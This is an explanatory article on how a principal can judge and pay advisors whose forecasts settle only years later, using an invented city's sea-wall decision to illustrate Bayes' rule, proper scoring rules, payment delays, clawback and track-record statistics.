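# Judging advice whose correctness is revealed only years later

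## Why advice that takes years to prove right or wrong is hard to judge

Governments, company boards, investment funds and private individuals regularly act on advice about the distant future. In the study of such advice, the principal is the person or body that receives the advice, decides whether to act on it and bears the result. The advisor, a person or an AI system, provides a forecast, a recommendation or both. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and when people learn its outcome. When the horizon is ten years or more, the principal has to decide whether to follow, pay and keep the advisor long before anyone can compare the advice with what happened.

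The following example is invented and used throughout. A coastal city plans to raise its sea wall. An advisor tells the city to buy out the low-lying homes behind the wall instead, and estimates an 80% chance that a storm tide (the combined height of the tide and a storm's surge) will exceed the planned wall's height by the end of 2041, fifteen years away. Other experts estimate a 20% chance. The average or median of their forecasts is the consensus forecast. The advisor's 80% is a contrarian forecast, which means that it is far from the consensus, whether or not the advisor has good reasons for it.

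The advisor has made both a forecast and a recommendation, and one can be right when the other is wrong. A tide gauge can show whether the forecast was correct, but not whether buying the homes was wise. Even if a storm tide tops the planned height in 2038, the buyout might have been a mistake, because a taller wall would have protected the same streets for less money. The buyout might also have been a sensible precaution against a serious risk even if no such tide comes by 2041. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), who sorted published predictions about AI into types, treated a plan as a special kind of conditional prediction that it will achieve its goal if someone carries it out. The city will carry out only one plan, so it will never see how the other would have gone.

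The city also has three tasks that are easily confused: choosing whom to listen to, paying the advisor in a way that rewards honesty and hard work, and deciding how much to do now, before the answer is known. A method that does one of these well may do another badly. Under formulas called proper scoring rules, for example, advisors expect the best score when they state what they actually believe, but a payment due in 2041 doesn't help the city decide today whether to buy any houses. If a flood would be ruinous and the first steps are cheap, the city can reasonably take those steps even if it thinks the advisor is probably wrong.

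### What the delay takes away

The first difficulty is the lack of quick, clear feedback. The psychologist Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of experts, and Klein their successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that skilled intuition requires reliable cues and a chance to learn them through practice with such feedback. Fire commanders and nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous."

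Skill at one task therefore may not extend to a similar one, a pattern that Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail. Someone who predicts tomorrow's water level in the harbour can check the prediction and adjust within a day, but has to wait fifteen years for one correction when predicting the highest tide of that period. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and the city's advisor may use a physical model instead, but someone still chose the model and its assumptions, and feedback on those choices is just as slow.

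Delay also reduces the number of successive trials. A 45-year career allows only three fifteen-year forecasts made one after another. An advisor can make fifty at once, but the results will all arrive together at the end of the fifteen years. Luu, who reviewed old predictions by well-known futurists, notes that only a tiny fraction of the people now making very distant predictions have any track record of making them.

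This is a serious loss, because a track record may be the best evidence an outsider can get. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. His answer relies on the fact that a layperson may be unable to check a claim at one date but easily able to check it at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A novice who sees an expert get many such claims right, each made before laypeople could check it, can infer that the expert has some special knowledge without sharing it. The city can't check the storm-tide claim until 2041, after it has already bought the homes or built the wall.

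A long delay also weakens the threat of being found out. Carrigan (2023), in *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that twenty years may be close to what remains of a typical forecaster's career, "bounding the reputational risk of a bold prediction." By 2041 the city's advisor may have retired, and an AI advisor will probably have been replaced by a newer system. Much of the council that took the advice will have left too, so there may be nobody left who can answer for it or who remembers to ask.

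### Old forecasts that nobody can grade

A principal may not be able to avoid the wait by studying long-range forecasts from decades ago. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that he could learn little from them.

Much of the difficulty came from vague wording. One forecast from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate "reliable" was. Another predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precisely worded forecasts could still be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially,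 and one counted people from age 15.

Most of the forecasts also came with no stated confidence, or only with words like "possibly" and "likely". A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if the forecasts were given at 50% confidence, but overconfident if they were given at 90%. Muehlhauser repeats a story from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner about how vague wording may mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy had taken it to be much more hopeful.

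The forecasting exercises also lacked any baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend or a poll of educated people taken at the time. Without one, a reader cannot tell a good forecaster from someone who picked easy questions. Many exercises had no plan for checking the results, which makes it doubtful how hard the forecasters were trying.

The city can avoid most of this by writing down now which gauge counts, what height in metres "the planned wall" means, and whether waves on top of the tide count. It can also record the advisor's 80% next to the other experts' 20%. For anything that is hard to word exactly, Muehlhauser describes a workaround, which is to name a judge or panel in advance and forecast their verdict. One public question about new nuclear-energy devices named two judges, and a panel of three physicists to decide if the judges disagreed. That is expensive, though,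 and over fifteen years the city would have to allow for judges who die or lose interest.

### Why surprising advice is harder still

If the advisor had endorsed the wall, the city would have had little to decide. To act on surprising advice, the principal has to set aside its own judgement and usually trust someone whose reasoning it cannot fully follow.

The usual substitutes for checking the facts do not help much. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A contrarian by definition has little agreement from other experts. Credentials also put contrarians at a disadvantage because, as Goldman points out, they ultimately rest on agreement with the people who confer them. Track records are sparse because results take years to appear. That leaves the argument,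 much of which a layperson cannot assess, and the question of who gains from the advice.

An advisor's manner doesn't indicate whether the advice is correct. Kahneman and Klein found that people can't tell their correct intuitions from their faulty ones by how they feel. Confidence often reflects how well the pieces of a story fit together, and weak evidence that repeats the same point fits together very well. A mistaken advisor can therefore be sincere and as confident as one who has seen something others missed.

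Judging advice by whether it seems plausible is also risky. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023) built a mathematical model of people who hear reports on a series of questions but never learn the true answers. These people can check the reports only against their own reasoning, which they know is imprecise but believe is unbiased, and they come to trust the sources that tend to agree with it.

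Suppose a council member's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth and, without the member noticing, also 0.1 with whatever favours building walls. A source that always reports the truth will then correlate at 0.1 with the member's reasoning, and so will a source that always reports whatever favours walls. Both sources will look equally accurate to the member. Even this small bias can mislead the member, because the member's reasoning is so weakly correlated with the truth. Consulting a wider range of sources may not fix this, and in the model it can make the distortion worse.

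### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The standard way to decide how much the city should change its view treats probability as a degree of belief. Joyce (2003), in *Bayes' theorem*, calls this approach subjectivist. Under this approach, rational beliefs obey the laws of probability, and evidence supports a claim when the evidence would be probable if the claim were true.

A forecaster can start with the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. If one in five comparable coastal towns had seen a tide that high in a comparable fifteen years, the base rate would be 20%. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. Calibration is measured across many forecasts. A flood in 2040 would not show that 80% had been the right probability, because events with a 20% chance also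 happen.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an example with one sick patient for every four healthy ones and a test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the odds that a patient is sick from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

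Suppose the city initially puts the chance of the storm tide at 20%, and thinks the advisor is four times as likely to give this warning if the tide is coming as if it isn't. The warning raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:4, so the city should now put the chance at 50%.

People often ignore the starting odds when judging a report. *Behavioural decision theory* reprints a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a night-time accident says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the probability that the cab was Blue at about 80%. But if the witness saw 100 of the city's cabs, they would correctly call 12 Blue and wrongly call 17 Green ones Blue, so the right answer is 12 out of 29, or 41%. Although the witness is usually right, their reports of the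 rarer colour are wrong more often than not, and the same can be true of a good advisor who reports something unlikely.

The result now depends on whether the "four" is justified. Peter Morris, who set out an early Bayesian theory of how to use experts in *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), offered one way to derive it. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), he proved that, for quantities on a continuous scale, a principal should multiply a calibrated expert's probability by the principal's own and rescale the result. If the same rule is applied to a yes-or-no question, the advisor's 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1, and the city arrives at 50% as before.

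A later reply, *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, objects that this rule leaves no room for overlap between what the principal knows and what the expert knows. In the city's case the overlap could matter in either direction. If the advisor also began at 20% and reached 80% on new evidence, that evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of 16, and a city that fully trusted it should go to 80% as well. If the advisor has only read the same tide tables as the city and likes to sound alarming, the ratio may be close to 1. The city has to judge for itself how often an advisor like this one would give such a warning in each case. These invented figures show how much hangs on it:

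| Chance of the warning if the tide is coming | Chance of the warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | City's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |

An advisor's interests can make their advice weaker evidence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Unless bad drugs were very rare, praise from a source that hardly ever criticises is poor evidence that a drug is good. The same concern would apply to advice about buyouts from a firm that makes its money managing them.

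A second advisor who agrees with the first may add no evidence. If the second had separate evidence that also multiplied the odds by four, the city should move from 50% to 80%. But Goldman shows that if the second is just as likely to echo the first whether the claim is true or false, the extra likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the city should stay at 50%. Likewise, if ten experts on the other side all put the probability at 20% but rely on the same flood model, together they deserve little more weight than the model alone.

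The city may not need an exact figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the buyout costs $100 million more than the wall and saves $300 million if the storm tide comes. On money alone, the buyout is worth it if the probability of the storm tide is above one third (odds of 1 to 2). Since the city starts from odds of 1 to 4, the advisor's warning would have to justify more than doubling them.

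## Proper scoring rules when payment comes years later

The city needs to know that the advisor actually believes the 80% it reports. Suppose the advisor believes the probability is 60% but reports 80%, thinking a higher figure will get more attention. Under Morris's rule, an honest report of 60% would move the city's estimate only from 20% to about 27%, which is too low to justify the buyout. The report of 80% would move the estimate to 50%, and the city would buy the homes.

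Proper scoring rules take away the reason to exaggerate, provided the advisor cares only about the score. The two best known are the Brier score and the log score.

### The Brier score and the log score

Let q be the probability that the advisor reports, p the probability that the advisor believes, and x the outcome, which is 1 if the storm tide comes and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error, so lower is better:

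Brier score = (q − x)²

A report of 80% scores 0.04 if the tide comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what happened, and higher is better:

log score = ln q if the tide comes, ln(1 − q) if it does not

Here a report of 80% scores −0.22 if the tide comes and −1.61 if it doesn't.

To see why the Brier score is proper, take the average of its two possible values, weighted by what the advisor believes:

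p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The advisor's report, q, affects only (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals the advisor's belief, p. The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest at q = p.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the city paid $1,000 for each percentage point that the advisor had assigned to the actual outcome. An advisor who believes 80% would expect $68,000 from reporting 80%, but $80,000 from reporting 100%. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 product failures in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. Under a linear score of this type, a forecaster who consistently predicted failures too early ranked first, ahead of one who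 had the same information and used it correctly. Two proper scores ranked them in the right order.

The Brier score is easier to turn into a payment because it can never be worse than 1, whereas the log score has no lower limit. An advisor who reports 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, and no contract can collect an infinite penalty. The city could instead promise A × (1 − (q − x)²) dollars, with A = $100,000. A report of 80% then earns $96,000 if the tide comes and $36,000 if it doesn't. By the algebra above, an advisor who believes p but reports q gives up A(q − p)² in expected payment. Reporting 95% while believing 80% therefore lowers the expected payment by 100,000 × 0.15², or $2,250.

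Because the loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, small exaggerations are very cheap. Reporting 85% would cost only $250.

### Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

When a forecaster has made many forecasts, a principal can split the average Brier score into parts that have different uses. For example, suppose a forecaster has 100 settled forecasts, half at 80% and half at 20%. If 70% of the events called 80% likely happened, and 10% of those called 20% likely happened, the average Brier score is 0.16.

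Overall, 40% of the events happened. Reporting that base rate every time would have scored 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The forecaster improved on this by sorting likely events from unlikely ones. The two groups' actual frequencies, 70% and 10%, each lie 0.3 from the base rate, so the credit for discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Both stated probabilities were 0.1 too high, which adds a calibration penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. The forecaster's score is therefore 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.16.

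| Forecaster | Base-rate score | Credit for discrimination | Calibration penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 80% or 20% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Sorts equally well, reports 70% or 10% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Always reports 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The forecaster in the last row is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows the base rate. A principal can correct a forecaster's poor calibration, for example by reading "80%" as 70%, but can't make up for a lack of discrimination. The city can't measure calibration or discrimination from the storm tide alone.

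### What fifteen years do to the incentive

People usually value future money less than the same amount now. They may also doubt that it will arrive, since the city could abolish the scheme or lose the contract. If these effects reduce the payment's value to a fraction c of its face value, the expected loss from misreporting becomes cA(q − p)². This is still smallest when q = p, so the rule remains proper, but the advisor has less incentive to report honestly.

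Suppose the advisor discounts future money at 5% a year and sees a 60% chance that the city will pay. Discounted over fifteen years, the $2,250 loss from reporting 95% is worth about $1,080 today, or about $650 after allowing for the chance that the city won't pay. An advisor could easily earn more than that in fees this year by sounding confident.

Suppose every extra percentage point of stated confidence brings the advisor $100 of other business now, or $10,000 per unit of probability. The advisor then does best by reporting p + 10,000/(2cA). For an advisor who believes 80%, that means reporting 85% if payment is immediate and certain, and 97% with the delay and the doubt. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how a formula that remains proper on paper can lose most of its influence on the advisor.

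Delay also weakens the advisor's incentive to improve the forecast. Suppose the advisor starts at 50%, and running a new flood model would shift that belief to 80% or 20%, with equal probability. The better forecast would raise the expected payment from $75,000 to $84,000. On the same assumptions, that $9,000 gain is worth about $2,600 today, so the advisor will not spend $5,000 running the model.

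Ban (2018) points out in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* that the proof of propriety also assumes that the advisor is neutral towards risk and ignores the effect of a forecast on later opportunities to earn. A cautious advisor might lower an 80% forecast to 70%, because the two possible payments would then be $91,000 and $51,000, which are closer together than $96,000 and $36,000.

An advisor who expects to update the forecast over fifteen years may also have reason to withhold information. Ban gives an example in which each reading of an unknown quantity is too high or too low by the same unknown amount. An expert gets a reading on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. Anyone with one high and one low reading can find the answer by averaging them. If the expert publishes on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of finding the answer on Monday.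 An expert paid for improving on the public forecast does better to wait, with a 75% chance of announcing the answer on Tuesday.

Ban's remedy is to pay less for improvements that a forecaster makes later. The discount depends on when the forecaster speaks, not on when the money arrives. In the settings that Ban analyses, if the discount is steep enough, forecasters do best by reporting promptly and honestly, unless their readings are perfectly correlated.

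### When a flood makes payment more likely

So far the chance of payment has been the same whether or not the tide comes. If it differs, the scoring rule stops being proper.

A flood in 2035 would send reporters and councillors back to the old forecasts. If no flood comes, December 2041 may pass without anyone remembering that the city owes an advisor money. Let s₁ be the chance of payment if the tide comes and s₀ the chance if it doesn't. The advisor's expected payment, divided by A, is

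p s₁(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) s₀(1 − q²)

Setting its slope to zero gives the best report:

q = p s₁ / (p s₁ + (1 − p) s₀)

The advisor maximizes expected payment by multiplying the honest odds of a flood by s₁/s₀, where s₁ and s₀ are the chances of being paid with and without a flood. If payment is certain after a flood and half as likely without one, honest odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1, so an advisor who believes a flood is 80% likely does best to report 89%. The log score gives the same answer. If a flood would instead ruin the city's finances and halve the chance of payment, the same advisor does best to report 67%.

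The other experts would face the same temptation. On the first assumption, those who believe 20% should report 33%, the buyout's break-even level. The city's whole panel could therefore lean towards the buyout, even though none of the other experts had changed their minds.

Impatience can produce this effect even when payment is certain, if the city pays as soon as the outcome is known. The advisor would be paid as soon as a storm tide came, but would have to wait until the end of 2041 if none did. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, illustrate the problem with a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. Alice can win the match in the second game, but Bob can't win it until the third. A forecaster who prefers early rewards therefore does best by overstating Alice's chances, by an amount that follows from the formula above. Suppose that the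 tide, if it comes, is equally likely to come at any point in the fifteen years. Discounting at 5% would then raise the advisor's best report from 80% to about 85.5%.

Impatience also shifts forecasts of when something will happen. Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster does best to report dates that are too early. If an event is certain to occur within fifteen years and equally likely at any time, a forecaster who discounts at 5% a year does best to report about a 59% chance that it occurs in the first half of the period, instead of 50%.

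To see whether people behave this way, they studied Metaculus, an online platform where forecasters earn reputation points through a log score. They compared 775 yes-or-no questions that had a fixed settlement date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, with 798 that could settle early only if the event happened. The main analysis compared how each of 202 active forecasters did on the two types of question, adjusting for differences in topic. When events happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% on the fixed-date questions but 79% on the others. The calibration penalty in the Brier score was 0.0023 for the fixed-date questions and about 0.011 for the others.

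The gap is clear, but impatience may not be its main cause. The median forecast had a horizon of only 118 days. Over that time, discounting at 5% a year would move a 70% forecast by less than half a point, so impatience could explain the gap only if the forecasters were extraordinarily impatient for their points. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they cannot use their data to separate impatience from a thinking error that affects the same questions. They find an error unlikely because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would not happen. But forecasts on those questions would also be too low if people generally expected change too soon.

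Public attention can have the same effect as early payment. Hoga and Lehmann describe earlier work on the "forecaster's dilemma", in which people look back at forecasts mainly after a disaster, so someone who always predicts disaster appears more accurate than a skilled forecaster.

The way a platform averages scores can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examines a Brier score weighted by participation over time, used on sites such as Good Judgement Open. Under this rule, an early forecast counts for much more if the event happens immediately and closes the question than if the question stays open for a year. For an event that can happen only in the first period, with true probability t, the report with the best expected score is t/(t + i), where i is that period's share of the question's full duration. If the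 period is one day in a year, someone who believes the probability is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 78%.

### Escrow, deferred pay and clawback

The simplest fix is to pay on a fixed date. The city could pay its advisor on 31 December 2041 even if the tide comes in 2029. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best option in most fields, although it makes a correct advisor wait and cannot delay the fame that an early flood would bring. They also consider raising later payments to offset impatience, which requires knowing how impatient the forecaster is. Correcting the reports afterwards is risky for a similar reason. If the city assumed that its advisor had doubled the odds, and halved them to compensate, it would turn an honest 80% into 67%.

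The city can address the doubt about payment by putting the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the contract's conditions are met. If the city deposits $100,000 now at 5% interest, the account will hold about $208,000 at the end of 2041. The advisor then receives the share set by the score, and the city gets back the rest. For an advisor who discounts at exactly 5%, reporting 95% instead of 80% again costs the equivalent of $2,250 today. An advisor who discounts at 15% would value the same loss at only about $575.

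The advisor may need to deposit money too. Under the simple payment formula, someone who knows nothing about tides can report 50% and collect $75,000 whatever happens. The city can prevent this by subtracting what the consensus forecast of 20% would have earned. The advisor, who reported 80%, then wins $60,000 if the tide comes and loses $60,000 if it doesn't. The rule stays proper because the advisor's report does not affect the amount subtracted. But if the advisor can keep a win and avoid paying a loss, the best report becomes 100%.

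Banks have long paid people before the results of their decisions are known. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority requires banks to hold back part of the bonuses of staff whose decisions can put the bank at risk. For those above certain pay limits, the bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. The bank can reduce the deferred part before paying it, which regulators call malus, and can demand back money already paid, which is called clawback. The minimum clawback period for these staff is seven years, extendable to ten for senior managers.

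On 15 October 2025 the PRA (2025) and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that senior bankers would wait four years for their full bonus instead of eight. The old wait was made up of seven years' deferral plus six to twelve months before they could sell shares they had received. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement behind the change, cites an internal analysis in which about 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision, and less than half within three. Banks may also pay interest on deferred cash, which partly makes up for the wait.

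The Dodd-Frank Act requires US regulators to write joint rules on bankers' incentive pay, but they had still not done so in March 2026. Federal Reserve officials had no progress to report that month, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

Deferring bankers' pay for four years is reasonable if most bad decisions come to light by then. For advice given to the city at the end of 2026, the same deferral would end in 2030, and even a ten-year clawback period would end in 2036, five years before the forecast settles. Banks take money back for misconduct, serious error, poor performance and failures of risk management, whereas an advisor who honestly reported 80% may have done nothing wrong if the forecast tide does not occur.

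The city could instead link clawback to the score. It would pay $100,000 now and later reclaim $100,000 × (q − x)², so the advisor would repay $4,000 if the tide comes and $64,000 if it doesn't. The incentive and the weakness are the same as before. If the city pursues its money only after a flood, when residents are angry with the experts who reassured them, every advisor has a reason to overstate the risk.

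### Scoring "when" forecasts before the event

A forecast that spreads its probability over different years can earn part of its score early. The log score is convenient for this because the probability of a tide in 2035 equals the probability of none by the end of 2031, multiplied by the probability of one in 2035 given none by then. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P(2035) = ln P(not by 2031) + ln P(2035, given not by 2031)

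Suppose the advisor spreads the 80% evenly over the fifteen years from 2027 to 2041, and the other experts do the same with their 20%. If no tide comes by the end of 2031 and one comes in 2035, their log scores are as follows.

| | Advisor | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no tide by end of 2031 | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Score known at end of 2031 | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Probability of a tide in 2035, given none by 2031 | 7.3% | 1.4% |
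| Score added in 2035 | −2.62 | −4.25 |
| Total | −2.93 | −4.32 |

The advisor trails after five quiet years but finishes well ahead. The interim result is weak evidence against the advisor, with a likelihood ratio of 73.3 ÷ 93.3, or 0.79. A city that had considered the two forecasts equally likely would lower its probability for the advisor's from 50% to 44%.

The city could also use this split to pay in stages. At the end of 2031 it would pay for the forecast of whether a tide would come by then. If none had come, it would pay at the end of 2036 for the forecast covering the five years after 2031. The advisor can choose the probability for each period separately, so honesty is best in every period even if the advisor heavily discounts the later ones. The city still has to pay on the scheduled dates, because paying as soon as a flood came would again reward the advisor for predicting an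 early one.

The shorter the stages, the less a forecaster loses at each one by misreporting. An event with a constant yearly risk of about 10.2% has an 80% chance of happening within fifteen years, and one with a yearly risk of about 1.5% has a 20% chance. With a $100,000 Brier payment each year, someone who believed the lower risk but reported the higher one would expect to lose only about $760 in the first year.

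Staged scoring works only if it includes the cases in which nothing has happened yet. Taggart and colleagues checked the forecasts in their simulation after four months, when about 21% of the products had failed. When they scored only those failures, the forecaster whose predicted failure times were too early again ranked above the one who used the same information correctly. They restored the right order with a version of the log score that also counts the surviving products. It scores the forecast for a failed product on the probability given to its failure time, and the forecast for a surviving product on the probability given to surviving to the cut-off.

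Researchers used a related score to compare two systems that forecast, seven days ahead, when an Australian river would flood. The systems issued forecasts on 665 dates, and on more than 81% of those dates the river did not reach even the minor flood level in the following seven days. The scores still showed that one system was better. A city waiting for a single storm tide has far less evidence for judging the advice it received.

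Taggart and colleagues prove that no score computed at a cut-off can reliably reward an honest forecast of the average waiting time, because that average depends on what happens after the cut-off. A median doesn't have this problem, so the city should ask for the year by which the tide is as likely as not to have come, or for the probability that it comes by a given date, rather than the "expected year".

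An early lead can also disappear. In the simulation, a forecaster who tended to predict failures too late was ahead of a less informed but unbiased rival at six months, and behind at twelve. A score computed in 2031 measures accuracy only up to 2031, so two advisors who agree about the years until then and disagree completely about the ten after that will get the same score.

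## How many settled forecasts it takes to tell skill from luck

An advisor can report honest beliefs and still forecast poorly. The most direct way to assess skill is to look at a record of settled forecasts, meaning those with known outcomes, but each one adds very little evidence.

Suppose that a skilled advisor's yes-or-no calls come true 70% of the time and an ordinary advisor's 55% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each correct call multiplies the odds that the advisor is skilled by 0.70 ÷ 0.55, or 1.27, and each wrong call multiplies them by 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. If one advisor in ten is skilled, the city should draw these conclusions:

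| Correct calls | Likelihood ratio for skill | Probability that the advisor is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.27 | 12% |
| 3 of 3 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 7 of 10 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 35 of 50 | 10.6 | 54% |
| 70 of 100 | 112 | 93% |

A single fifteen-year forecast that comes true raises the probability that the advisor is skilled from 10% to only 12%, and one that fails lowers it to 7%. Even if all three of the fifteen-year forecasts that fit into a career came true, the city's estimate would rise to only 19%. About one ordinary advisor in six would get all three right by luck, and about two skilled advisors in three would get at least one wrong.

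Getting 63 or more of 100 forecasts right is evidence of skill. About 7% of ordinary advisors would do this well, and about 5% of skilled ones would not.

These figures assume the forecasts are independent. A hundred forecasts that all rely on one sea-level model may succeed or fail together. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 results is about as precise as the average of nine independent ones.

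Evidence builds up faster when forecasters disagree strongly. If the storm tide comes, the result will favour the advisor's 80% over the other experts' 20% by a factor of 4, and three such results in the advisor's favour would give a factor of 64. Smaller differences take far longer to detect. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) compare a well-calibrated 70% forecast with a poor 60% one. If the true probability is 70%, the better forecast gains 0.07 on the Brier score when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.01. It would take about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a standard that luck alone would meet one time in twenty.

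### Contests between simulated forecasters

Nikos Bosse had earlier studied the problem by simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023), written for Metaculus. Bosse generated questions with known probabilities, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and drew an outcome for each. One forecaster always reported the true probability, while others reported it with varying amounts of random error. Bosse compared their log scores and repeated the simulation a thousand times.

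The perfect forecaster beat the least accurate one in 92% of 50-question contests. A blog post, *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, gives the least accurate forecaster's average error as 12.5 percentage points, but wrongly reports the 92% as the result for 100-question contests. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of the 50-question contests.

Winning is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because one of two equally good forecasters has to win. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time. The blog post estimates that an 80% chance of reaching significance requires about 200 questions.

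A reader of the simulation objected that if 100 questions aren't enough to tell two forecasters apart, the difference between them might not matter. Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten points does matter. For the city, whether it matters depends on the true probability. The buyout breaks even at a probability of one third, so a ten-point error could reverse the decision if the true probability were 28%, but not if it were 70%.

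Real forecasters can differ more in accuracy than the simulated ones. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran forecasting tournaments, called its most accurate participants "superforecasters". According to *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, the best of them had Brier scores of about 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the rest of the crowd. That gap is about twice the one between the perfect and worst simulated forecasters, so it should be easier to pick a few excellent forecasters out of a crowd than to rank two good ones.

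The project's method still required many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, pose at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. With fifteen-year questions, the city could not choose its forecasters this way until 2041. Atanasov and Himmelstein also review quicker methods, such as measuring how close each person's forecasts are to the consensus.

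### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

A forecaster who comes first may have been partly lucky, so their results on the next set of questions are a better test of skill. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied 326 volunteers who forecast 188 geopolitical questions in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The questions lasted 68 days on average. The volunteers' measured skill on the first 94 questions to settle correlated with their skill on the other 94 at 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method.

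With a correlation of 0.4, someone who leads the average by a given amount in the first half will typically lead by only 40% of that amount in the second. Short records explain some of this drop, since the average volunteer had answered only 14 questions in total. If random error were the only cause, the correlation would rise to about 0.7 for records four times as long, according to a standard formula from psychological testing.

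The three researchers also tried to predict accuracy on the last 108 questions from earlier results, activity on the site, test scores and personal details. Once 80 questions had settled, a model using simple average accuracy explained 34% of the differences between forecasters. A model that allowed for the difficulty of each question and the timing of each forecast explained 57%. Past performance became a better predictor than test scores after only 20 questions. But until about 40 had settled, the number of forecasts people had made was the best predictor, and it partly reflected how often they revised their views.

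In a second season with 547 paid online workers, the more detailed model explained 35% of the differences after 80 questions and 53% after 200. Forecasting skill therefore persists, at least over months, but this doesn't show whether it also carries over to forecasts about the distant future.

### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

A principal without time for a tournament could test its candidates instead. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance between forecasters in their average accuracy. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87 between test results and accuracy.

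*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes a main study with 1,194 participants and 36 questions about figures that change over time, such as US food-price inflation. The researchers used answers from the second, fourth and sixth rounds to predict accuracy in the first and seventh, which were about a month apart. The evidence therefore concerns short-range forecasts by the same people within a single study.

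The test includes some real forecasting questions, so it is partly a short track record. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) looked at the reasoning tests alone, which included tests of how people revise probabilities after new evidence and whether they mistake a 9-in-100 chance for a better one than 1 in 10. Scores on the reasoning tests had a correlation of about 0.67 with accuracy, so they explained about 45% of the variance.

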